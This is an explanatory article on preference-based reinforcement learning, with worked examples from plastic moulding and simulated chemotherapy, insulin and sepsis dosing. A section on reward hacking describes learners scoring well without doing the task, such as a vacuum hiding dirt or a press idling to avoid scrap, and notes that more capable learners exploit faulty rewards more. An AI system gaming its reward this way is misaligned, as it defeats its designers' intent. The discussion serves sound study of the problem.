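# Preference-based reinforcement learning with few human judgements in industry and medicine

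## What is preference-based reinforcement learning?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer to make sequences of decisions when nobody can reliably score the results. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the computer tries actions, receives a number after each one, and changes its behaviour to make the total as large as possible. In the preference-based kind, a person instead compares two results and says which is better, and the computer uses a collection of these answers to estimate what it should aim for.

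Preference-based reinforcement learning appeals most where decisions matter and scores are hard to write down. By 2017, reinforcement learning had spread from games and robots to industrial and medical problems. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) observed in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that the success of reinforcement learning often depends on how much prior knowledge the designer puts into the score.

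### States, actions and rewards

An injection-moulding press that makes plastic housings can serve as an example. Its state at any moment is the melt temperature, mould temperature, pressure and pellet moisture. An action is a change to one of the settings. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run, such as the two hours after start-up. A segment is any continuous piece of a trajectory.

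The same terms apply to a person with diabetes who injects insulin. The state is the latest glucose reading plus recent meals and doses, the action is the next dose, the policy is the dosing rule, and a trajectory might be the record of two weeks.

What remains is the reward function, a rule that gives each state and action a number. For the press it might be minus the weight of scrap. For the patient it might be the hours spent in a healthy glucose range, less some penalty for each dangerous low (how large a penalty is exactly the awkward part). The standard formal object is a Markov decision process, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define by six things: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the reward function *R*, the distribution of starting states, and a discount factor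 γ between 0 and 1. The total reward of a trajectory τ with *H* steps is

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}R(s_h,a_h)$$

and the learner looks for the policy with the largest expected total. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a patient this is a real demand, since the state then has to include whatever in the history still matters.

Wirth and colleagues keep the rest of the definition but replace *R* with a probability, ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂), that a judge prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂. It is a probability because judges make mistakes. The learner sees only a finite list of the judge's answers, not ρ itself. A comparison, or query, is one question to the judge about which of two trajectories or products is better, together with its answer. The judge may be an operator, a clinician, a patient or a program. The definition usually drops discounting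 too (γ = 1), so that the judge need not account for the decay of later rewards.

Two groups published this idea independently in 2011. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, were working on swarms of small robots. They had no good simulator for the swarms, and no human could stand in for the robots well enough to demonstrate the task. Instead, the robot showed a behaviour, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, and the robot used the ranking to propose the next. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, came from preference learning, the branch of machine learning that learns from comparisons. They objected to numerical rewards such as the −60 that one chemotherapy simulation assigned to a patient's death. Their own comparisons came from simulated runs, without human judges.

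The 2017 survey has an author from each of these two papers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used deep neural networks to extend the method from small problems to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts. Most people who know the method know it through its descendant, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train chatbots. Kaufmann and colleagues treat reinforcement learning from human feedback as the broader term because it also covers corrections, ratings and comments in plain language, but they acknowledge that many researchers use the two names interchangeably.

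### The learning loop

With a reward model, meaning an estimate of the unknown reward function, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The current policy controls the press or doses the patient, and the program records the trajectories. In the first round the policy can be existing practice.
2. The program picks two trajectories, or two segments, to compare.
3. The judge looks at both and answers.
4. The program fits the reward model to all the answers so far.
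5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so as to raise the total reward that the model predicts.
6. The new policy produces new trajectories, and the cycle starts again.

In Christiano and colleagues' version these steps run side by side, so the judge and the learner do not wait for each other.

The choice of pair in step 2 matters a good deal. One common method is to fit several reward models to different samples of the answers and ask a person to judge the pair on which the models disagree most. Christiano and colleagues found that this method worsened performance on some tasks, so it does not always reduce the number of human judgements needed.

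Preferences are also harder to interpret when trajectories start in different states. If the patient has influenza at the start of one fortnight but not the other, the judge's answer may reflect the influenza rather than the dosing. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories with different starting states. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless compared segments that generally began in different states, and their method still worked. But those segments were clips of one or two seconds from simulated robots and games, and the same may not hold for patients.

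In step 3 the judge can usually give more than two answers, including "equally good" and "I cannot compare these". A clinician who sees better glucose control in one fortnight and fewer frightening lows in the other may well mean that she cannot compare them, not that they are equally good. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as half a vote for each side and discarded incomparable pairs. *SENIOR* (2025), a recent method for simulated and real robots, instead gives each side of an incomparable pair half a vote. This pulls the two estimated rewards together, whereas discarding the pair leaves them unchanged.

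The judge answers questions throughout training, rather than all at the start, because a reward model is reliable only near the kinds of trajectory the judge has seen. Step 5 pushes the policy towards whatever the model scores highly, including trajectories it scores highly by mistake. If the loop continues, those trajectories appear in the next batch and the judge can reject them. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting answers during training improved results and kept the policy from exploiting the model's weaknesses, and Kaufmann and colleagues report later experiments with similar results. A single pass over existing records is possible, and may be the only option allowed in a plant or on a ward, but it gives the judge no chance to correct these errors.

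### From answers to rewards

Step 4 needs a rule connecting rewards to answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring a trajectory a logistic function of the difference in total reward. Writing R₁ and R₂ for the two totals,

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare predicting a person's preferences from rewards to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

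To fit the reward model, the program searches for parameters that make the actual answers probable. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

$$\text{loss}=-\mu\log P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)-(1-\mu)\log P(\tau_2\succ\tau_1)$$

where μ is 1 if the judge chose the first trajectory, 0 if the judge chose the second, and ½ for a tie. The program adds this up over all comparisons.

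Suppose the current reward model gives one two-week course of insulin doses a total reward of 2 and another a total reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, that the clinician will prefer the first. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the clinician does prefer the first, and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the clinician prefers the second.

The size of the correction depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the gap, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, in opposite directions. An answer that the model predicted therefore widens the gap a little, and the opposite answer narrows it almost three times as strongly. A tie gives a loss of 0.81, which the program can lower to 0.69 by making the two totals equal.

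The clinician judges a whole fortnight of treatment, but the reward model has to score each state and dose within it. A single comparison doesn't show which dose led to the preference. The model can learn this only from many comparisons, in which some doses appear repeatedly in the preferred fortnights. Researchers call this difficulty the credit assignment problem. Shorter segments reduce it because they contain fewer doses that could explain the preference.

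Knox and colleagues found that the sum of rewards in a short segment predicts people's answers less well than regret does. Regret measures how far the actions fell short of the best ones available. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives this finding in its appendix as the reason for using whole trajectories, even though they make credit assignment harder. A clinician may prefer a day on which a patient came down steadily from a very high reading to a day of comfortable readings and careless doses, even if the second day has the larger sum. If we assume that people add up rewards, we will misread that answer. However, regret is harder to work with because computing it requires the best policy, which the learner is still trying to find.

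Look again at the formula and the totals themselves disappear: only R₁ − R₂ is left. Totals of 100 and 99 would have given the same 0.73 and the same losses. The zero point of the reward is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues simply shifted their model's output to an average of zero. (There is a small trap here. Adding a constant to the reward of every step cancels only if both trajectories have the same number of steps.)

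The scale is arbitrary because the data cannot distinguish larger rewards from a more consistent judge. Doubling every reward turns the difference of 1 into 2 and raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88, and a more consistent judge would produce the same rise with the original rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a version of the formula that multiplies rewards by a coefficient for the judge's consistency, and note that one cannot identify the coefficient without a known reward to calibrate it against. Most work sets it to 1, so the scale of the learned reward also reflects the judge's consistency.

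Neither freedom changes which policy is best, at least when all trajectories have the same length, but both limit how the predicted rewards can be used. A predicted reward of 7 for a new dosing rule has no unit and no threshold for acceptability. Even if the reward model ranks that rule above the old one, both may be unfit for use, so any limit on scrap or dangerous glucose lows has to come from another source.

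### Learning without a reward model

There are two other ways to get from comparisons to a policy. One is to learn the policy directly. Instead of asking which rewards would explain the judge's answers, the program adjusts the policy until it is more likely to produce the preferred trajectories than the rejected ones. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a compact recent version. It multiplies together the probabilities that the policy gives to each action in a trajectory, call the product π(τ), and sets

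$$P(\tau^{+}\succ\tau^{-})=\frac{\pi(\tau^{+})^{\alpha}}{\pi(\tau^{+})^{\alpha}+\pi(\tau^{-})^{\alpha}}$$

for a positive constant α. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with α log π(τ) standing where the total reward stood. If α is 1 and the policy is twice as likely to take the actions in one trajectory as those in the other, the formula gives the first a two-thirds chance of being the preferred one.

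The other way is to learn a model of the preference relation itself, which predicts which of two actions the judge would choose in a given state. Cheng and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each pair of actions, so five possible doses would need ten classifiers. In a given state, every classifier casts a weighted vote, and the action with the most votes ranks first. The learner can use the full ranking to see which other actions might be worth trying. The ranking doesn't show how much better one dose is than another, which Cheng and colleagues regarded as an advantage because the learner can choose well without that information.

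Comparing actions is harder than comparing whole trajectories. To say that 6 units of insulin are better than 8 in a given state, a clinician has to predict what follows from each dose, whereas a trajectory already includes the consequences. Wirth and colleagues therefore rate action comparisons as demanding and trajectory comparisons as the least demanding.

A reward model has a large advantage when judgements are few because, once fitted, it can score trajectories that no judge has seen. Some direct methods use judgements far less efficiently. Wirth and colleagues describe one that ranks whole policies against each other and cannot reuse an answer when a new policy is introduced. Kaufmann and colleagues add that engineers can test a reward model separately from the policy. Direct learning went almost unused for years, and its recent revival has come mainly from language models, where trajectories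 are very easy to generate.

### Demonstrations, ratings and advice

One alternative to comparisons is to have the expert demonstrate the task. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert was maximising some internal reward and tries to recover it from the demonstrations. This needs an expert who can perform the task well. Akrour and colleagues only need an expert who can recognise which of two behaviours comes closer to the goal. An operator who doesn't know which settings produce a clean housing can still tell a clean one from a warped one. The learner can also end up better than the expert. This is difficult with demonstrations alone, because every trajectory comes from the expert and nobody evaluates anything new.

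Demonstrations do not uniquely determine the reward either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) considers an idealised case with unlimited data from an expert who chooses better actions more often, but not always. Even then, several changes to the reward would not alter the expert's behaviour. One is potential shaping, which assigns a value to each state and adds the change in that value to the reward at every step, so the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are summed. Another is any change to the reward for transitions that can never occur.

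Numerical ratings are the stronger alternative to comparisons. A judge who scores each run from 1 to 10 gives more information per answer than one who picks a winner, and ratings can be converted into comparisons but not the reverse. However, a 7 on Monday may not mean the same as a 7 on Friday. A rating depends on a standard that the judge has to remember, whereas in a comparison the other item is the standard. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that comparisons are generally easier to give and less prone to bias and inconsistency. They also report that each comparison carries little information (at most one bit if there are only two options), so a reward model can easily learn to favor an incidental feature that the preferred trajectories share.

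Wirth and colleagues describe a robot that learned to hand a bottle to a person, where a mixture of comparisons and ratings seemed to work better. They ask for more experiments with human judges before anyone draws a general rule. When evaluation time is the bottleneck, an extra bit or two of information per answer would be worth having if the judge can supply it reliably.

Preference-based learning differs from learning with advice, where the learner keeps its numerical reward. For example, an operator might tell a learner that already minimises scrap to avoid a certain temperature early in the run. The hint speeds up learning, but the amount of scrap still defines the goal. In preference-based learning, the comparisons define the goal, so the method can be used when no trustworthy numerical reward exists.

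### Answers and runs

Papers in this field often describe a method as "sample-efficient", which is ambiguous because a sample can be an answer from the judge or a run of the system. A method can need few of one but many of the other. Each answer has an evaluation cost (the time or money spent judging one comparison), and each run has a production cost (the time, material or risk involved in making one thing to be judged).

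Wirth and colleagues assume that answers are usually harder to obtain than trajectories, because answers need a person, while a robot or simulator can produce trajectories largely unattended. Christiano and colleagues worked under the same assumption when they trained simulated robots with 700 answers from a person. Each answer took three to five seconds, so the judging took less than an hour in total. Those answers covered less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment, and the rest required only computing time.

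The same arrangement would take much longer with the insulin patient. If each comparison sets one new fortnight against the best so far, 700 comparisons take 700 fortnights, or nearly 27 years. The clinician's hour of judging adds almost nothing to that. A press is quicker, but 700 two-hour runs still take 1,400 hours of production, and much of the output is scrap while the policy is poor.

The number of answers can be a misleading measure even of the judges' time. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had in its later work, but used less than ten times as much human time, because their judges watched clips of a second or two instead of the whole trajectories that Akrour's judges watched.

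Theorists now tend to count steps in the environment and queries to human judges separately. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2022) describes an algorithm with one guarantee for the number of steps and another for the number of queries, where the leading term for steps grows faster with trajectory length. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) focuses on reducing queries. Its algorithm gathers a batch of trajectory pairs and uses statistical experimental design to select the informative ones, which several judges can then compare at the same time. This helps a hospital with busy clinicians and plenty of recorded trajectories more than it helps a factory where every trajectory uses up material.

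In the 2011 procedure of Akrour and colleagues, the expert placed each new behaviour in a ranking of all the earlier ones, and the program extracted every ordered pair from the ranking. Ranking ten runs this way yields 45 comparisons. Many of these follow from the others, so together they provide less information than 45 independent answers, but they require no further runs, which makes the method useful for the factory.

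## Why is it hard to write a reward for a treatment or a production line?

If an engineer could write down a numerical reward that captured a good production run, or a doctor one that captured a good course of treatment, ordinary reinforcement learning would be enough and nobody would need to collect human comparisons. The case for asking judges therefore depends on how badly hand-written rewards perform.

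Wirth and colleagues name four problems with reward functions. The learner may find a way to score well without doing the task. Hints meant to speed up learning may distort the goal. Some outcomes seem to need an infinite penalty. Several aims may have to be combined into one number, although nobody knows how much weight each should get. A small change to the reward can then produce a very different policy.

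### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without performing the intended task. Wirth and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward when its camera detects no dirt. It can earn this reward by covering up the dirt instead of cleaning the floor.

Suppose the engineers at the moulding plant reward their press for keeping the weight of scrap low. A press that stands still makes no scrap, so it gets the best possible score. The engineers can subtract points for idle time, but the learner could then pack less plastic into each housing, so that every reject weighs less. The engineers have to anticipate each such loophole or discover it in production.

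A similar problem arose in cancer dosing. DOTmed, a medical trade outlet, described a program that chose at each interval between a full dose, part of a dose and no dose. It received a reward whenever a clinical model predicted that the tumour would shrink, but the researchers also had to make sure that it did not simply hand out doses. A reward for shrinking tumours does not account for the drug's effects on the rest of the patient.

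Better learners can make the problem worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built four environments with faulty rewards and varied the learner's capability, for example by giving it a larger model or finer control over its actions. The more capable learners typically collected more of the written reward and less of the true one. A reward that has worked well may therefore fail when the learner is upgraded. Reward models fitted to comparisons have the same weakness, which is one reason to keep asking the judge during training.

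### Reward shaping

True measures of success, such as whether the patient is alive after six months or the batch passes inspection, usually arrive late. Booth, Knox and colleagues, a group from Bosch and several universities, explain that a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise is hard to learn from, so experts usually replace it with a denser one, which they find by trial and error. Using extra rewards to guide the learner is called reward shaping. Each extra reward is a hint about how to reach the goal, but it also becomes part of the goal.

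At the press, the engineers might add a small bonus for every minute that the mould stays near its recommended temperature. On a day with damp pellets, a different temperature might give better housings, but the learner would lose the bonus by switching to it. If the bonus is large enough, the learner will stay near the recommended temperature even though the housings warp.

Potential shaping avoids this because its bonuses cancel over the run. But someone still has to choose a value for each state, and poor choices can slow learning.

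Medical researchers routinely shape rewards. For sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, *medDreamer* (2025) combines changes in an organ-failure score and in blood lactate, using three weights that clinicians set in advance, and adds a final reward for survival. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the organ-failure score, on the grounds that it suits sequential treatment better than a reward based only on the final outcome.

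### Outcomes that seem to need an infinite penalty

A hospital wants to avoid a patient's death above all else, and plant managers may feel much the same about an accident that injures an operator. The obvious score for such an event is minus infinity, but the learner then cannot choose between policies that carry different risks of it. The learner ranks policies by their expected total reward, which is an average over everything that might happen. Any risk of death makes that average minus infinity, so a policy with a 1% risk scores the same as one with a 50% risk.

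Designers pick a finite penalty for an event such as death, so enough reward elsewhere can offset it. If death subtracts 60 points and each month free of cancer adds 15, four such months offset one death.

Another option is to take the dangerous event out of the reward and set a limit instead. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) does this for sepsis. It uses an organ-failure score as the reward and adds a separate constraint on blood lactate, with a cutoff of 8.5 millimoles per litre, to keep the policy away from unstable conditions that the reward may miss. Designers no longer have to assign those conditions a penalty in the reward, but they still have to choose the cutoff.

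### Unknown trade-offs

Suppose one setting of the press produces 240 housings in two hours, of which 5 are rejects, and a faster setting produces 267, of which 11 are rejects. The faster setting yields 21 more good housings and 6 more rejects, so it is better only if the loss from one reject is less than the gain from 3.5 good housings.

A plant that makes plastic housings knows what the plastic costs, but it probably doesn't know the cost when a warped housing passes inspection and a customer returns it. That cost could easily determine what the reward should favour.

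Wirth and colleagues note that designers in this position have to try different weightings until one produces the kind of policy they expected. In doing so, they compare results and decide which is better, as a judge does in preference-based learning, but they don't record their judgements.

Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy instead use several reward functions at once to analyse data from clinical trials. Their algorithm finds every action that no other action dominates, where one action dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This postpones the choice of how to weight the criteria, but the clinician still has to choose among the remaining actions.

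### A simulated course of chemotherapy

Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009) built a simulator in which all of these difficulties appear. They wanted to learn a dosing policy from a clinical trial in which patients receive randomly varied doses, and they first tested the idea on an invented, generic cancer. Researchers have used the simulator as a test case ever since.

A patient's state has two parts, tumour size *Y* and toxicity *X*, where higher toxicity means that the patient feels worse. Each month for six months the policy chooses a dose *D* between 0 and 1. The state then changes as follows:

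$$Y_{t+1}=Y_t+\big[0.15\,\max(X_t,X_0)-1.2\,(D_t-0.5)\big]\cdot\mathbf{1}(Y_t>0)$$

$$X_{t+1}=X_t+0.1\,\max(Y_t,Y_0)+1.2\,(D_t-0.5)$$

A dose above 0.5 pushes the tumour down and toxicity up by the same amount, and a dose below 0.5 does the opposite. The tumour and toxicity also increase each other. The two maxima keep these effects from falling below their starting levels. The last factor in the first equation is 1 while there is a tumour and 0 once it has gone, so a cured patient never relapses.

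The risk of death depends on a hazard rate λ, which rises with both tumour size and toxicity:

$$\lambda=e^{-4+Y+X},\qquad P(\text{death in the month})=1-e^{-\lambda}$$

where *Y* and *X* are the values at the end of the month.

Zhao and colleagues then needed a reward. They scored each month by the following rules, adding one score for toxicity and one for the tumour if the patient survived:

| What happened during the month | Score |
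|---|---|
| The patient died | −60 |
| Toxicity fell by 0.5 or more | +5 |
| Toxicity rose by 0.5 or more | −5 |
| Toxicity changed by less than 0.5 | 0 |
| The tumour was gone | +15 |
| The tumour shrank by 0.5 or more but remained | +5 |
| The tumour grew by 0.5 or more | −5 |
| The tumour changed by less than 0.5 | 0 |

The reward has eight scores and four thresholds, two for toxicity and two for the tumour. Zhao and colleagues explain that death has a high penalty because overall survival is the main outcome in most late-stage trials, and that a cure deserves a relatively high bonus. Both reasons are sensible, but neither justifies choosing 60 over 40 or 600.

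If a patient starts with a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5, a dose of 0.7 changes tumour size by 0.15 × 0.5 − 1.2 × 0.2 = −0.165 and toxicity by 0.1 × 1.5 + 1.2 × 0.2 = +0.39. A dose of 0.1 instead changes tumour size by +0.555 and toxicity by −0.33.

| Dose | Tumour after a month | Toxicity after a month | Risk of death | Score if the patient survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.335 | 0.89 | 15.6% | 0 |
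| 0.1 | 2.055 | 0.17 | 15.6% | −5 |

The higher dose leaves a smaller tumour, but the patient feels better on the lower dose, so neither dose is better on both measures. Tumour size and toxicity add up to 2.225 in both cases, so the risk of death is the same. The −60 penalty for death therefore does not separate the two doses in this month.

The higher dose wins by five points only because the tumour growth of 0.555 under the lower dose is just over the threshold of 0.5. Raise the thresholds to 0.6 and the two doses tie. Lower them to 0.3 and the order reverses. The higher dose now loses five points for the rise in toxicity, while the lower dose gains five for toxicity and loses five for the tumour, for a total of 0. (This is the score for one month, and the learner maximises the sum over six, so the best policy need not change as easily.)

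The thresholds also allow a positive total score for toxicity when toxicity has risen overall. If it rises by 0.46 in each of two months and falls by 0.5 in the third, the toxicity scores add up to +5, although toxicity is 0.42 higher than at the start.

Accounts differ on how much such choices matter over a whole treatment. Fürnkranz's group, whose work comes next, reports that Zhao and colleagues noticed a strong influence on the results. In their 2009 paper, Zhao and colleagues are more cautious. They write that it is unclear how changing the numbers would affect the resulting policies, and call for further study.

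Their learned policy still did well in the simulator, where about 44% of patients survived the six months, compared with 38% under the best constant dose. One patient with a tumour size of 1.05 received doses of 1.00, 0.74 and 1.00. The tumour disappeared in the third month, and the patient received almost no treatment afterwards.

This works because of the simulator's equations. While there is a tumour, the dose moves tumour size and toxicity in opposite directions, so their sum and the risk of death hardly change. Once the tumour is gone, a low dose reduces toxicity and the tumour doesn't grow back. A good policy for this simulator therefore eliminates the tumour quickly and then stops. That policy relies on the cancer being unable to return, so it offers little medical guidance.

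### Replacing the scores with a preference rule

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, kept the simulator and threw out the scores. Instead they used a rule for comparing two courses of treatment:

- If the patient survives one course and dies under the other, the course with survival is better.
- If the patient dies under both, the two are incomparable.
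- If the patient survives both, one course is better only if it dominates the other on two measures, the highest toxicity during the six months and the tumour size at the end.

This last condition is called Pareto dominance. It doesn't require weighing the tumour against toxicity, but it can't rank two courses of treatment when each is better on one measure.

For training, they simulated 1,000 patients with random starting values between 0 and 2, and allowed four doses: 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. For each pair of doses in a given state, the program simulated ten pairs of treatment courses and applied the rule to each. It recorded a preference only if one dose won significantly more often. Four doses make six pairs, so each state required sixty comparisons. The program then trained classifiers on the recorded preferences, using the method Cheng and colleagues had described a year earlier, and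 repeated the process with the improved policy up to ten times.

The test used 200 new simulated patients. No constant dose was better than another on both tumour and toxicity, because higher doses reduced the tumour but increased toxicity. A mixture of constant doses, in which each patient is randomly assigned one dose at the start and keeps to it, could beat choosing doses at random each month on both measures. No such mixture could beat the learned policy on both. The learned policy also had the best average rank for risk of death, and the difference from the other policies was statistically significant.

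So a learner can find a policy that adapts usefully to the patient without the eight scores. However, the experiment did not compare this policy with the one Zhao and colleagues obtained from their scores. The learned policy beat constant and random doses, but that is easy for any method that can react to a patient's state.

The rule also deals with the four problems less completely than it first appears to. It puts survival first when comparing single outcomes, but it does not compare risks, so it does not work as an infinite penalty for death. A dose that leads to death in one of ten simulated courses loses that one comparison. If it wins the other nine on tumour size and toxicity, the program records a preference for it. Death then counts for as much as any other lost comparison, so the rule still gives it a finite penalty, even if nobody wrote one down.

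Pareto dominance does not settle the trade-off between tumour and toxicity. A clinician shown the two results of the worked month might well have an opinion about which patient is better off, but the rule cannot use that opinion.

### Learned rewards against hand-written ones

Xu, Kamra and Liu made the missing comparison in *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained neural networks on the same chemotherapy model with the same four doses. Two separately trained policies treated each simulated patient, and a rule decided which course of treatment was better. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, and both policies then learned from it. The table shows average survival over ten training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

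| Method | Survival |
|---|---|
| Random doses | 17.8% ± 0.9 |
| Scores of the kind used by Zhao and colleagues | 18.8% ± 5.8 |
| Best constant dose (0.4) | 19.9% ± 0.6 |
| Method of Fürnkranz and colleagues | 21.8% ± 0.6 |
| +1 for survival, −1 for death | 27.0% ± 3.0 |
| Weighted reward, best weights from a grid search | 29.0% ± 3.4 |
| Reward learned from comparisons | 31.5% ± 1.4 |

The constant dose of 0.4 gives 20% survival here and 38% in Zhao and colleagues' work, so survival figures from different papers are not comparable. Within the table, the elaborate scores did barely better than random dosing, and results varied widely between runs. The earlier preference-based method also did worse than the plain +1 and −1 rewards, so using preferences does not guarantee a good result.

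The learned reward's 4.5-percentage-point lead over the plain one is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 2.5-point lead over the grid-searched reward is much less certain, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. A second version of the learned reward, which scored changes in how promising the patient's state was, reached 30.5%, with as much spread as the grid-searched reward.

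Xu and colleagues tested whether using two agents gave the preference-based method an unfair advantage. They trained two agents on the plain reward and kept the one that did better on separate validation patients. Survival rose only to 27.4%, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the gap. In the preference-based method, the two agents also produced different treatments to compare, and performance dropped when both used the same network.

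For the 31.5% result, the rule only ranked a course ending in survival above one ending in death, so the comparisons added no information beyond what the plain reward already contains. If *p* is the chance of survival, the plain reward's expected total is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is largest when survival is most likely. Changing the rewards for survival and death to +100 and −1 would not change the best policy, as long as the total has no discounting.

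Yet Xu and colleagues found that such changes affected the policies their learner reached, and that the numbers that worked well differed from one random start to another. The likely explanation is that the plain reward was correct but hard to learn from. The learned reward gave the agents a score at every step, which is a form of shaping. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that judges know something the written reward left out.

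The trade-off problem did appear when they added tumour size and peak toxicity as separate aims. They tried weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for each of the three aims, which makes 37 distinct combinations. Many of the resulting policies kept tumours small or toxicity low but worsened survival. The comparison rule put survival first and avoided this, but the other two aims still conflicted, with one improving while the other got worse.

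In this study a program, not a clinician, compared the courses of treatment. It compared about 10,000 pairs in each round of training and found a winner in only about 2,000 of them. Survival was poor when Xu and colleagues discarded the undecided pairs, and rose above 30% only when they counted each one as half a vote for each side. A hospital would have to pay for that many answers, which a simulator can supply for free.

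They repeated the exercise with a simulated sepsis patient, again using a rule to make the judgements. The program had to decide when to run two-hour sessions of blood purification between the 5th and 18th hours, and it had access to only 8 of the 19 quantities that drove the illness. The two versions of the learned reward gave slightly higher survival than a hand-written reward, with 6.8% and 14.5% fewer sessions. A weighted reward reduced the number of sessions further, but more patients died.

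Work on chemotherapy dosing has not moved far beyond such simulations. The 2026 review *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* still describes reinforcement learning for dose adjustment as something researchers are exploring in simulated patients.

### A person against a hand-written reward

Finding out whether a written reward misses something people care about requires asking them. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, using a small drone that had to fly continuous vertical loops. Their hand-written reward added points for speed around a target circle, subtracted points for leaving the circle's plane, and subtracted a little for jerky commands.

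One person then watched pairs of simulated clips, each 1.25 seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. It took 1,064 pairs to collect 1,000 usable answers, because the judge could not tell which clip was better in the other 64. The judge called 76 of the 1,000 pairs ties. In the remaining 924, the judge's choice matched the reward's ranking 561 times, or 60.7%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

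The person who designed the reward was also the judge, so a misunderstanding of the task cannot explain the disagreement. Merk and colleagues conclude that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and look, and that these qualities are hard to express as a score for each instant.

The 39% disagreement figure needs careful reading. The program chose some of the pairs because its reward models disagreed about them, and those are likely to be close calls. A 1.25-second clip also doesn't show much of a loop. Merk and colleagues did not show the judge the same pairs twice or bring in a second judge, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement came from the judge's inconsistency. Perhaps a good deal of it did, though probably not all.

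The judge also could not see everything the reward measured. Merk and colleagues point out that a viewer sees the drone's path but not its energy use or the commands behind it. Similarly, an operator looking at a plastic housing can see its surface but not the stress inside, so when the operator's judgement differs from the reward, the reward may be right.

Despite the disagreement, the policy trained on the hand-written reward and the policy trained on the person's answers both flew the loops on a real drone. The clearer gain from using the person's answers was convenience. Merk and colleagues went on to train a policy to fly a vertical figure of eight from a person's answers alone, without writing a reward for it or changing any settings.

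The 60.7% comes from one judge, one reward and one manoeuvre, so it can't be applied to medicine or manufacturing. A clinician who compares whole courses of treatment, for example, faces a different task. But a hospital or plant that already has a written reward could run the same kind of check with little effort. It could draw pairs at random from its records, ask an expert which of each pair is better, and count how often the reward agrees. Two hundred pairs would give the agreement rate to within about seven percentage points. Showing the expert some pairs twice would also show how often they give the same answer.

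## How many comparisons are needed, and what reduces the number?

Suppose a plant has 1,000 candidate policies for its moulding press, and an operator compares them two at a time. Each comparison has two possible answers, so nine comparisons can produce at most 512 different sequences of answers, and ten can produce at most 1,024. Any of the 1,000 policies might be the best, so no method can be sure of finding it with fewer than ten comparisons.

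Wrong answers raise that number. If the judge errs with probability *p*, an answer carries at most

$$C(p)=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For a search among *n* candidates, *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) gives log₂ *n* divided by *C*(*p*) as the natural target.

| Wrong answers | Bits per answer | Answers needed for 1,000 policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
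| 10% | 0.531 | 19 |
| 25% | 0.189 | 53 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 343 |

These figures are a little low for high confidence in the result. The lower bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) has an extra term for confidence. For a 99% chance of finding the right policy, the bound is about 24 answers if 10% are wrong and 69 if 25% are.

The last row of the table can apply even to an operator who never errs. A comparison usually shows one run of each policy, and a good policy can have a bad run, for example because the pellets were damp. If the better policy produces the better run only 60% of the time, an operator who judges every pair of runs correctly will still pick the worse policy 40% of the time.

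### Why real tasks need more

To reach these numbers, each question has to rule out about half of the remaining policies. That is possible if the policies lie in a known order. Say they differ only in melt temperature, and the housings improve up to some temperature and get worse beyond it. Comparing two neighbouring temperatures then shows on which side the best one lies. (It also means comparing two nearly identical housings, which is hard on the operator.)

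If 1,000 policies have nothing in common, comparing two of them gives no information about the other 998. Finding the best policy then takes at least 999 comparisons, even with a perfect judge, because every other policy has to lose at least once. If 10% of the judge's answers are wrong, a bound in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (2023) implies that at least about 1,830 comparisons are needed to keep the risk of picking the wrong policy to 1%.

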